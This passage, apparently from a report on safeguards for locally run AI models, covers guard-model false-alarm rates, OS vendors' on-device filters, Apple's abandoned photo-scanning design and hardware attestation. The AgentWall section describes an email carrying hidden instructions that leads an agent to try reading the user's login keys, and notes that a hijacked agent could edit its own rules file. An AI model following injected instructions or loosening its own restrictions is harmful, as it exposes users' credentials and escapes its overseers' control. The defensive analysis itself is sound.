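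The choice of harmless prompts in a test can affect the result more than the choice of guard. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set each guard's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how many harmful ones it caught. When the harmless prompts were everyday requests, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts. When they were innocent questions that sound dangerous, it caught only 15% to 31%, while another guard, WildGuard, still caught at least 97.5%.

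Lawyers would quickly run into filters that flag legitimate questions. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested a guard model on 238 legitimate questions about Chinese law, such as whether a certain act counts as a crime. Before it was adapted, the guard flagged 85 of them (35.7%). After further training on similar questions, it flagged one. The training also lowered the guard's accuracy on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, until Chen mixed general examples back in. A law firm could justify that work, but a single user is more likely to turn the filter off.

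### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the guard blocks 90 of those. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of its blocks that are correct is therefore

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%.

A family that sends 50 requests a day would see about one wrong block every day and one correct block every three weeks.

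Even if the guard caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of flagged requests that are harmful would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. A developer who wants people to keep a filter switched on should therefore usually work on false alarms first.

A filter's published precision can be misleading if harmful requests are rarer in use than in the test. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test, 99.3% of Llama Guard 3's blocks were correct, but 91% of the prompts were harmful. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of its blocks would be correct. The figure in actual use should be higher, because many of the harmless prompts in the test were chosen to look harmful.

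A high rate of false alarms matters less if the filter's response is mild. Showing a helpline to someone writing a sad short story irritates them briefly. Refusing to continue the story, or emailing their employer, does much more harm. An app can reserve blocking for very high scores and use a gentler response below that.

### The cost on a personal machine

A guard uses memory that the main model could otherwise use. At the compression rate that Epoch AI assumed for its gaming card, an 8-billion-parameter guard takes up about 4.3 gigabytes. This reduces the largest main model that fits on the card from 40 billion parameters to about 32 billion, before counting the guard's working memory. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs far more memory than that guard. According to TechInformed, it fits on a card with 16 gigabytes, half of what the gaming card has.

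Small guards avoid most of this overhead. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports one that uses about 1 gigabyte and takes 8 milliseconds per prompt, though that time was measured on an H100, a data-centre card. On the RTX 3090, an older gaming card, *Harmful Intent* measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Few people would notice that delay before an answer begins. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, guards of this size take seconds.

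Checking answers can be slower because a guard that checks only finished answers has to wait for the model to write them. At 25 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would leave the user looking at a blank screen for 20 seconds. The app can check the text in pieces, but the first few sentences may give little sign of what follows.

Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals as the model runs. *Harmful Intent* reports that this added about 4 milliseconds. Probes suit local inference because the runtime has access to those signals. But a probe works only with the model it was made for, as Chen points out, and people who run models at home often try new ones.

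Some apps could use a small guard first and call a slower one only when the first is unsure. Chen set the cut-off for "unsure" by looking for the value θ that minimises

R(θ) = P(wrong verdict) + γ · P(blocking a harmless prompt),

while keeping the average delay below a limit. The number γ makes false alarms count for more than other mistakes. In a live test, the small classifier settled 123 of 130 prompts alone. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement on its own servers, where safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing power in some recent launches. A home user would have to supply that power for a benefit they rarely see.

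### Checking what an agent does

Guard models check text, but an agent can run a harmful command even when the text it writes is harmless. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source program that checks the commands instead. It sits between an agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, and the agent's tools, and compares every proposed action with a written list of rules.

Suppose an agent is looking for an invoice when it opens an email with hidden instructions to fetch the user's login keys. If the model falls for them, it proposes to read the file that holds the keys. AgentWall receives this proposal before anything happens and looks at the type of action, the file or command involved and, for network traffic, the destination. It then makes one of three decisions:

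- **Allow**, for example when the agent reads a file in the project it is working on.
- **Deny**, for example when it tries to read login keys or cloud passwords.
- **Ask**, for example when it wants to delete database records or install software with administrator rights. The user sees the exact action and approves or rejects it.

AgentWall logs every decision. In this example, it blocks the theft without recognising the email as an attack, because the rule about keys applies regardless of why the agent asks for them. This is an advantage over a guard model, which has to notice the hidden instructions among ordinary text.

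Aravind tested AgentWall's default rules with 14 tool calls on a Mac, and 13 produced the expected decision. AgentWall denied access to keys and passwords, denied a command to delete a database table, and allowed ordinary work inside the project. When a script sent 35 commands in under a minute, it allowed the first 30, its limit, and blocked the rest. A decision took 0.2 milliseconds on average, far less than the action usually takes.

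The one error was on a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall denied the command when it should have asked the user, because a rule against deleting the entire disk also matched the beginning of the folder's path. Nothing harmful got through, but mistakes like this matter because a user whose routine work keeps getting blocked will loosen the rules.

The test is weak evidence of how AgentWall would perform in daily use. A script submitted the 14 calls directly, so no agent was pursuing a task, no attacker was adapting to the rules and no user was deciding what to approve. Fixed rules also work best against the dangers their writer anticipated, as Yang's experiments showed.

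Aravind acknowledges that AgentWall protects only against actions that pass through it, and that people in a hurry may approve something unsafe. AgentWall also cannot check facts that its rules don't cover. If a criminal sends a forged invoice, AgentWall can prompt the user to confirm the payment but cannot detect that the account belongs to the criminal.

The rules need protection too. AgentWall keeps them in a file on the user's computer, and changes take effect immediately. That is convenient, but a hijacked agent that could edit the file could loosen its own restrictions. None of the 14 tests covered this attack. Anyone who installs such a tool should make sure the agent doesn't have permission to change the rules.

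### Safety settings that users choose

In 2025, Sokhansanj proposed a broader version of these ideas called "ethical runtime environments", which would be optional safety layers around a local model. Users could configure, modify or disable these layers. A therapist might block answers that could harm vulnerable patients, parents might set limits for their children, and a laboratory working with dangerous material might keep a record of every request.

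One component would check that nobody had tampered with the model before it reached the user, to help people avoid unknowingly running an altered copy. Users could still alter the model deliberately. Another component, an "ethical governor", would stop the model when it crossed a boundary and wait for the user's express permission to continue. Sokhansanj did not build or test any of this, and its value depends partly on whether people would adopt it.

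A therapist has good reason to use a filter, because a harmful answer could injure a patient and end the therapist's career. So does a company that sells a homework app to schools, since it might lose the contract after one bad conversation. Parents want the protection too, but they need a filter that works with a few clicks. For all of these people, a filter with many false alarms may be worse than none, because they will have spent time and patience on it before giving up.

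The volunteers and companies that maintain runtimes have less to gain from filters than from checks that stop outside attackers. When a filter blocks something harmless, they get the complaints, while the benefits of filtering go mostly to other people. Users who dislike the filter can switch to a rival runtime or, if the code is open, publish a version without it. Without checks against attackers, a runtime could get a reputation for letting strangers steal files, which would drive users away.

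Sokhansanj suggests that governments could offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal liability, to developers and users who adopt responsible practices. This could persuade a business to adopt them if it expects to be sued when something goes wrong. An anonymous hobbyist who shares a runtime for free has much less to fear from a lawsuit, and so less to gain from the protection. Someone who wants help with fraud has no reason to install software with safety controls.

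### Who can switch the check off

Like other removable safeguards, these checks help people who want protection from mistakes and outside attackers, but they do not stop a determined user. Casper and colleagues observe that users can switch off filters outside the weights, and Aravind does not claim to defend against malicious users with administrator access.

Runtime maintainers choose the default settings, which gives them the most influence over ordinary users. If Ollama shipped with a small self-harm filter turned on by default, many people would have it without choosing it. However, the maintainers cannot make anyone install that version or keep the filter on.

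App developers know more about what their users are doing. The developer of a children's story app can set strict thresholds that would make no sense in a tool for crime novelists, and can hide the settings. This restricts a child who only uses the app, but not an adult who opens the same model directly in another program.

Employers can make an optional check compulsory if they own the computers and staff lack administrator rights. An accounts department could then require approval for every payment an agent proposes, and employees could not disable the rule. The employer still has to prevent staff from running a second runtime without the check, or put a similar check in a network gateway.

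On a home computer, the user can normally change all of these settings. But a parent who keeps the administrator password can make a filter hard for a child to remove, even though the parent could remove it in a minute. How much the same filter restricts someone can therefore depend on whether they have the password.

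## Controls built into the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft can limit which settings users can change on devices that run their operating systems, and they can send those devices new software. Because an operating system sits beneath every app, these companies can build two kinds of control into it. They can supply their own model and filter its inputs and outputs, or they can inspect the pictures and text on a device, regardless of what produced them.

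### Models that come with the system

On a recent phone, an app that summarises messages can use a model provided through the operating system instead of including its own. On Apple devices, it can call the Foundation Models framework, which passes the request to a model with about 3 billion parameters that comes with the operating system. On Android, it can call AICore, a system service that runs Google's Gemini Nano. Chrome downloads its own copy of Gemini Nano for websites to use, and Windows offers apps a small model called Phi Silica. The app's developer writes the prompts, but the vendor chooses, runs and filters the model.

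Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the company's filters, which it calls guardrails, check the developer's instructions and the model's tool calls as well as the user's words. They also check the output, so they can stop a harmful answer even if someone wrote the prompt to get past the input check. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe similar input and output filters around Google's model. Google also trains the model to avoid harmful answers and adds safety examples when it adapts the model to a particular app.

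The safety filter in Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind Chrome, has separate thresholds for each browser feature and each category, such as toxicity or sexual content. It can check the prompt, the raw output, or the answer alongside the prompt for context. It can also check an answer while the model is still writing it, starting after a minimum number of tokens and repeating at regular intervals. If a feature's settings don't include these partial checks, the user sees nothing until the whole answer has passed. Another option holds back text that looks unsafe and releases it if later words make it acceptable.

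| | What the vendor filters | Can an app relax the filter? | How fixes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | Instructions, prompts, tool calls and output | Partly, for tasks such as summarising | Operating system updates |
| Gemini Nano on Android | Prompts and output | Google documents no way to | AICore updates the model |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | The code supports checks on prompts and output | Google documents no way to | Chrome looks for a new model when it starts |
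| Microsoft's Windows AI APIs | Prompts and output, in four categories of harm | An app can change the severity levels, within limits | Windows Update |

These models all work offline, using whichever versions of the model and filter the device already has. A laptop that stays offline for a year therefore keeps its filters but misses a year of fixes. According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, the company has released three versions of its model, with versions 26.0, 26.4 and 27.0 of its operating systems. Chrome can update its model faster. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser downloads a new model in the background and switches to it without a restart.

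The vendors can update filters as a hosted provider does, but they are much less able to notice patterns across requests. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes AICore as having no direct internet access and keeping no record of prompts or answers. If someone asks Gemini Nano for the same fraudulent email 500 times, the filter judges each request separately, and no account history builds up. The same design protects other users' privacy, which is one of the main reasons to run a model on a phone.

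### What an app's developer can change

A system-wide filter has to serve both a children's story app and a police reporter's notes app, so the vendors let developers adjust it to different degrees. Apple offers a permissive setting for apps that transform text the user already has. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to be on Apple's staff recommends this setting to "turn the guardrails off" when summarising news articles. The model may still refuse, because the setting doesn't change its training.

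The permissive setting also covers only plain text. When an app asks for structured output, such as a table of match results, the default guardrails apply. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a sports app developer reported that the guardrails blocked data about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player who shares a surname with the American president.

Microsoft grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and lets developers set a limit for each category, separately for prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's guide to content moderation, the default is "medium", and "low" lets less through. Microsoft lists a more permissive "high" setting as unavailable, though its sample code selects that setting for sexual content in prompts. So developers can make the filter stricter, but it is unclear whether they can make it looser than the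 default.

Google offers the least flexibility. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the manual for calling Chrome's model from a website, covers the language, format and length of the conversation but describes no option for the safety filter. MDN's *LanguageModel*, an independent reference for web developers, lists every parameter of the main command, and none relaxes a filter.

Even so, the vendors leave much of the responsibility with developers. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's user experience. Apple gives the example of an app that invents bagel flavours. Apple's guardrails would not block a recipe just for containing nuts, but the app's developer can ask users about allergies and warn them. The operating system lacks the information for that check, just as the network in Saltzer, Reed and Clark's example could not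 determine whether a file had reached the disk intact.

### Mistakes that arrive by update

When a vendor controls the filter for every app, a badly chosen setting affects all of them at once. During testing of Apple's framework, developers on the forum reported that the guardrails rejected mainstream political news and any article about someone's death. The developer of a camping app saw more than half of its prompts fail, including questions about purifying water. Another found that the model would not name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional countries Gondor and Westeros. Both kinds of question worked in the next test version.

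These forum reports show that a filter can change even when an app's own code stays the same. They can't be used to estimate how often the guardrails fail, because people post on such forums when something breaks. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests that used to work had started to fail around the time of iOS 26.5. Another developer's health app had summarised users' own glucose and menstrual data since early 2026, but then every prompt failed on a test version of iOS 27. According to *Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta for health app prompts*, the guardrails passed these prompts, but the new model refused them.

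With an open-weight model, that developer could have gone back to the previous model file. Apple's model changes with the operating system, so neither the developer nor the user can install the new system and keep the old model. This also lets Apple correct a dangerous answer on every updated phone, including those whose owners would never have looked for a fix.

### Models the user installs separately

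None of these filters checks a model that the user installs separately. Someone with a Mac can ask Apple's model a question, get a guardrail error, then open LM Studio and ask an open-weight model the same question. An app can also switch models automatically. One developer on Apple's forum had a test journal with an entry about a violent crime against a friend, and considered sending such entries to a downloaded model whenever the guardrails blocked them.

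Websites can likewise use Chrome's model or run their own on the visitor's graphics card, according to *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), Google's plan for releasing the Prompt API in Chrome 148. Employers can block Chrome's model with either of two policies, but neither affects LM Studio. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* state that the browser cannot prevent people from seeing its model's weights on their own devices.

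An operating system can enforce permissions on any program. A Mac can require the user's approval before an app opens the Documents folder or turns on the microphone, whichever model the app contains. Permissions matter most against outside attackers. The Chromium project tells its programmers to assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. Models that read risky material should therefore run in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, and people should be able to review generated text before it goes to anyone else. Even if an attacker fully controls the model, an agent cannot leak the contents of a folder it lacks permission to open.

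### How Apple planned to scan photos

Client-side scanning applies to content from any source, so it could in principle cover the output of a separately installed model too. The best-documented design came from Apple, which announced in August 2021 that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies had run such checks on their servers for years. Apple planned to do the matching on the phone, and only for photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Turning off iCloud Photos would also turn off the scan.

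An ordinary checksum is no use for this purpose, because saving a photo at a slightly different size changes the checksum completely. Apple used a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same when a picture changes only a little. Its version, NeuralHash, ran each photo through a neural network that Apple had trained to give similar results for altered copies of the same picture, and turned the result into a 96-bit code. The rest of the process went as follows:

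1. Child-safety organisations supplied hashes of known abuse images. Apple would use only hashes that at least two organisations, working under different governments, had both supplied.
2. The phone compared each photo's hash with an encrypted copy of this list. The encryption hid the result from the phone, so its owner could not learn which photos matched.
3. The phone attached an encrypted voucher to the photo, containing the result and a small version of the picture, and uploaded both.
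4. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had reached a threshold, initially 30 matches.
5. A second, separate hash on the server checked those pictures again. Apple's staff then reviewed them and, if they confirmed the matches, closed the account and reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house.

Apple enforced the threshold with mathematics as well as policy. Each account had a secret key s, which the phone hid in a polynomial of degree 29:

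f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Every matching photo gave Apple one point on this curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, 30 points determine a polynomial of degree 29. Apple could not open a single voucher with 29 matches, because every value of s would still be possible, but a 30th match would let it calculate f(0), which equals s, and open them all.

### Why the threshold matters

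Suppose a person has 10,000 innocent photos and the hash wrongly matches one photo in a million. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The expected number of false matches is 0.01. For such small values, the chance of two or more is about 0.01² / 2, or 0.005%. The differences look small as percentages, but not across a billion accounts of this size:

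| Matches needed to flag an account | Chance for one innocent account | Innocent accounts flagged in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About 10 million |
| 2 | 0.005% | About 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.000017% | About 165 |
| 4 | 0.00000004% | Fewer than one |

Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion per year. Its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) reported 3 false matches in a test on 100 million photos, but Apple assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 matches would meet the target even for a library of five million photos.

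The assumption of independence fails in real photo libraries. Parents often take ten nearly identical pictures of the same child, and if the hash wrongly matches one, it may match them all. If the 10,000 photos consist of 1,000 such bursts, and the pictures in each burst all match or all fail to match, the chance of two or more false matches rises from 0.005% to 0.1%. A threshold of 30 still gives good protection, since three separate bursts would have to match, but it gives much less against someone who deliberately sends a victim many pictures made to match.

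The bigger problem for AI is that a list of known images cannot include newly generated ones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, reported in 2023 that offenders were making new ones with open image models on their own computers. To detect these, a phone would need a classifier that judges what a picture shows, and classifiers make far more mistakes than matching against known images does. If a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent photo in a thousand, someone with 30,000 photos could expect 30 false flags, and would have about a 50% chance of reaching Apple's threshold for a report.

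Human review catches some of these mistakes, but not all. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's classifier flagged the pictures after his phone backed them up, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

### The objections and the withdrawal

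Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers published the fullest critique, *Bugs in our Pockets*, in October 2021. They argued that moving a scan from the server to the phone extends its possible reach from what people upload to everything stored on the device. Apple limited its scan to photos bound for iCloud, but the limit was set in software that Apple or a government could later change.

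They also pointed out that the public cannot inspect the list. Nobody can publish a collection of abuse images for checking, and a hash does not reveal the picture it was made from, so people cannot tell whether a new entry represents an abuse image or a protest poster. Apple's rule about two organisations in different countries made it harder to plant an entry, but users still had to trust Apple, both organisations and the governments with authority over them.

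A scanner on the phone also gives attackers a copy to study. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had found a version of NeuralHash in an existing release of iOS and produced pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second hash on its servers would catch such pairs. The second hash protects fairly well against false accusations, but not against evasion, because a picture that the phone fails to match never reaches the second check.

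Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, disagreed with the critics in a 2022 paper, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They saw no reason why companies could not scan safely on devices in many situations, given the right safeguards, and warned against treating every design as equally dangerous. They were partly right, since Apple's threshold and split list limited false reports far better than a crude keyword search would have. But those safeguards dealt with accuracy, and the critics mainly feared that the scanning would be redirected at other material.

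Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. When the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, asked why, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, replied in 2023 that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple had accepted much of its critics' argument. The decision harmed victims whose pictures still circulate, and in December 2024 some of them sued Apple for abandoning the system.

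### Warning the user instead of reporting them

Apple kept a second feature from the same announcement, now called Communication Safety. When a child receives or tries to send a picture that contains nudity, the phone blurs it, warns the child and suggests ways to get help. A classifier on the phone detects the nudity, so it can recognise new pictures, including AI-generated ones, and Apple doesn't learn the result. The original plan would also have alerted parents of children under 13 who viewed or sent the picture anyway, but Apple dropped the alert after critics warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents. Adults can turn on a similar warning for themselves.

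Google's equivalent uses SafetyCore, a system component that Google began installing on Android phones in late 2024. SafetyCore classifies a picture when an app requests it. Google Messages uses it to blur nude images and to warn people before they send one. Adults can turn the warnings on, and teenagers' accounts have them on by default. Many owners first learned about SafetyCore when they found it on their phones, and some took it for a secret scanner. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, looked into it and said it did not report anything to Google.

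False alarms do much less harm here than under Apple's photo plan. If the classifier mistakes a beach photo for a nude, the user taps once to see it, no reviewer or police officer gets involved, and no account is closed. A vendor can therefore accept a higher error rate and catch new images as well as known ones. But the warning works only if the user cooperates. It may stop a 12-year-old from sending a picture under pressure, but an adult who collects such pictures leaves it off. In Clark and Blumenthal's terms, this is a trust-to-trust design, because the check serves the person whose device runs it.

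### Proposals in Britain and the European Union

Governments have mostly tried to regulate messaging services instead of phones. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse images, even in private messages. A service that encrypts messages end to end can look for these images only on users' devices. Ministers said in September 2023 that Ofcom would issue such an order only where it was technically feasible, which postponed the argument over scanning users' devices.

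Newer British proposals deal with the device directly. In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the government aimed to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images, and promised to work with technology companies on this. The strategy itself placed no legal duty on the companies. Members of the House of Lords proposed a stronger measure, an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would require phones and tablets sold in Britain to have tamper-proof software to block child abuse images.

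A nudity blocker of this kind would have to distinguish children from adults. If it applied only to children, it would resemble Communication Safety without the option to continue. If it applied to every device until the owner proved their age, adults would have to identify themselves to use their own cameras freely.

The European Commission proposed a broader law in May 2022. It would have let authorities order services to search for known and new abuse images and for attempts to groom children. In 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the member governments' meetings, proposed a version requiring messaging apps to scan pictures and links before encrypting them. Denmark dropped compulsory scanning that October after Germany declined to support it. In November the member governments agreed on a text that leaves scanning voluntary. The European Parliament's position, from 2023, allows targeted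 orders but exempts end-to-end encrypted messages. Neither side therefore entered the negotiations that followed demanding compulsory scanning on people's devices, though critics of the governments' text worry that its general duty to reduce risks could push services towards such scanning.

### Age signals from the operating system

California chose a control that gives apps the user's age group and doesn't examine any content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025. As signed, it applies from 1 January 2027. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must collect the user's age or date of birth. It then sends apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Developers must request this signal when a user downloads and launches their app, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age group.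 For devices set up before 2027, companies have until July of that year to add the age question.

The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A parent can enter the true age when setting up a child's phone, but the law doesn't require anyone to check an identity document, so a teenager setting up their own laptop can claim to be an adult.

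An age signal could also help with filtering, because a model cannot reliably tell a child from an adult by their prompts. An app that runs a local model could read the signal and choose a stricter setting for a child, without sending the conversation anywhere. The signal would not help with a child who runs llama.cpp from the command line, because that program has no children's setting.

The law defines an operating system provider as anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system on a general-purpose computing device. That appears to include the volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system that anyone may modify. They could add the question to their installer, but anyone could publish a copy without it, and many Linux projects have no company that could be fined.

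### Who a system-level control binds

An iPhone's hardware starts only operating systems that Apple has signed. If Apple built a scanner into iOS, owners could not remove it by installing another operating system, though they could still keep particular pictures off the phone. Owners of Windows computers can usually install Linux instead, and owners of many Android phones can replace the system with more effort. People with a locked phone and no other computer have the least choice, and they include many children and people on low incomes.

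Large image and language models need a powerful graphics card, so people who seriously misuse local models tend to run them on desktop computers, where the owner can change everything. A compulsory scanner on phones might catch their pictures when someone else receives them, but it wouldn't be on the computer that made them. Device-level scanning for AI misuse would therefore inspect many ordinary users and miss much of the group it was meant for. It is better suited to protecting children from what they receive, since the child's own phone is the right place for that check.

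*Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023) showed that the danger of a change in target is real. Jain, Crețu, Cully and de Montjoye trained a hash model that detected copies of known images as well as an ordinary one did, but also recognised one chosen person's face 67% of the time. Whoever ran the system could turn on this second function by adding a single picture to the list. An auditor who tested only how well the model found known images would have missed the hidden function.

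Users already have to trust Apple and Google, which could add a spying function to any update, as defenders of scanning can fairly point out. Scanning would still add a risk, because a company can more easily refuse a government's demand if complying would mean building something new. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Once a scanner is running on every phone, a government needs only to ask for another entry on the list, perhaps under an order that the company may not discuss. Such pressure can be strong. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after Britain's government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

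Scanning text for dangerous AI output would make this problem worse. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and specialists can agree on a list of known images. No comparable list exists for "dangerous" advice about chemistry, hacking or politics, so the operator would have to write a policy and revise it often. Users could hardly tell a legitimate revision from an illegitimate one. A vendor that still wants such a check can limit the harm by showing the result only to the device's owner, who will at least notice when the warnings start to cover something new.

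## Controls built into chips and devices

An iPhone can block an altered operating system from starting because the check begins in code built into its chip, which the owner cannot change. Some chips can also prove to a distant server which software they are running, and keep data in memory that the machine's owner cannot read. A developer can use these features to run a closed model on someone else's computer without revealing its weights. It is much harder to make a chip detect and block harmful work.

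### Keeping weights secret from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor and its memory that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that their own staff cannot read the customers' data. When a closed model runs on a customer's server, the developer instead wants assurance that the customer cannot read the weights.

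Suppose a hospital wants to run a closed model on its own server so that patient records stay in the building. The developer agrees, provided that nobody at the hospital can copy the weights. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends releasing weights, keys and data only after the machine has shown what it is running. The exchange typically works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the file, which is useless without the key.
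2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the first program before running it. Each program then does the same for the next, up to the runtime and its filters, and the chip adds every hash to a running record.
3. The developer's own server, called the verifier, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the record and the number together, with a private key that has been inside it since manufacture. This signed statement is the attestation. The random number stops the hospital from sending an old statement again.
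4. The verifier uses the chipmaker's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the record with a list of approved ones.
5. If they match, the verifier sends the decryption key in a form that only the TEE can open.
6. The runtime decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering questions.

The record in step 2 grows by the rule

rₙ = H(rₙ₋₁ ‖ H(pₙ)),

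where pₙ is the nth program, H is the hash function, rₙ is the record after that program, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any program, or the order in which they load, changes the final record. If the hospital's administrator deletes the filter, the verifier sees an unfamiliar record and keeps the key.

An approved runtime can still load a poisoned model, so Microsoft also wants the verifier to check provenance, using signed evidence of who built each component and on what system. The components include the weights, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the index of documents the model searches, since these all affect what the model does. But a document from a trusted source can still contain a hidden instruction.

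A machine can also change after it passes the check, so Microsoft treats the release as a lease that expires when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. This gives the developer something close to a hosted provider's power to withdraw a model. A 30-day lease would let the hospital keep working through a long connection outage, but it would also let a withdrawn model keep running for up to a month.

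### What the hospital can still do

In this arrangement, the filter on the hospital's server is much harder to remove than a guard model on a home computer. The hospital can switch the whole system off but can't run this model without its filter. Developers could use the method to offer their strongest models for local use without publishing the weights. In 2025, Google began selling Gemini for customers' own data centres with hardware protection of this kind.

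These controls don't stop the same server from running other weights. If the verifier withholds a key, the hospital can load Kimi K3 outside the TEE, because an open-weight model needs no key. To prevent that, the chip would have to reject every model without an approved signature. A processor can't easily do this, because weights are numbers in memory, like a photograph or a spreadsheet, and the owner may have written the program that multiplies them. Games consoles solve the problem by running only approved programs, so a console's owner can't use it as a general-purpose computer.

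Attestation also doesn't check whether the model behaves well. Microsoft warns that protected memory doesn't stop a manipulated model from acting through channels it is allowed to use. An agent can pass every check, read an email containing malicious instructions and pay the wrong account. Microsoft's remedy is a layer of fixed rules outside the model that must approve each action and holds the passwords, similar to AgentWall. The chip attests to these rules too, so a hijacked agent could not loosen them undetected. The owner wants these rules to work, as with other defences against outside attackers.

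### Protections on phones and home computers

Phones have had TEEs for years, mainly to guard fingerprints and payment keys. Running a model in one is difficult because the protected memory is small and the phone's AI processor often sits outside it. *SoK* found no widely adopted system that lets app developers do this easily. Researchers have built many prototypes, with different costs:

| Protection | Example in *SoK* | Cost | Weakness |
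|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling the model file | DynaMO cut the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 99% to 53% | 28% more memory | The app must still produce the original model's answers, which reveals information |
| Tying the model to one app | MMGuard makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere | Start-up takes 50–69% longer | The check runs in software that the phone's owner can alter |
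| Running the whole model in a TEE | TZ-LLM protects a language model's weights and working memory | 5–28% longer before the first word, then 1–5% slower | Each type of chip and runtime needs its own support |
| Scrambling weights before sending them to a faster, unprotected processor | ArrowCloak restores the correct results inside the TEE | About 46% slower than the same design without scrambling | Researchers recovered private weights from earlier schemes |

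TZ-LLM's delay would be acceptable in most apps, so speed alone does not explain why developers rarely use TEEs for models. Compatibility is probably the bigger obstacle, because an app has to work on hundreds of different phones.

These protections also have to withstand users who own the device. *SoK* notes that attacks on a running model are most practical on the attacker's own device. TEEs on servers are stronger, but their owners can break them too. In October 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from TEEs on current Intel and AMD server processors, including keys that sign Intel's attestations. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation that a machine is running software it isn't running. Microsoft recommends physical controls for threats that measurement can't detect, but the hospital controls access to its own server room.

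Home computers are poorly suited to attestation. Intel dropped SGX, its TEE for individual programs, from new consumer processors in 2021, so PCs with those processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, whose copy protection depended on SGX. Nvidia introduced confidential computing, which extends a TEE to the graphics chip, on its H100 data-centre chip but not on its gaming cards. Microsoft says that without this extension, a privileged program on the machine may be able to read the decrypted weights on their way to the graphics chip.

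Most of this research serves the companies that make models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published between 2019 and 2025. About half of the defences protected intellectual property, although only a quarter of the attack studies concerned it. Roughly a third of the attack studies dealt with adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model give a wrong answer, but the review found no studies of defences against them. *SoK* reports that some scrambling tools make such attacks harder, so part of the gap may come from how the reviewers sorted the studies. Still, defences against copying a model do little for people harmed by its wrong answers, such as a patient whose skin-cancer app misreads a photograph.

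### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Chipmakers could instead limit what a chip will compute, whoever supplies the software. In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. Miners were buying so many gaming cards that players couldn't get them, because the cards were good at the calculation that miners repeated for a chance to earn new coins. Nvidia said that the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's firmware would check one another, so that nobody could remove the limit.

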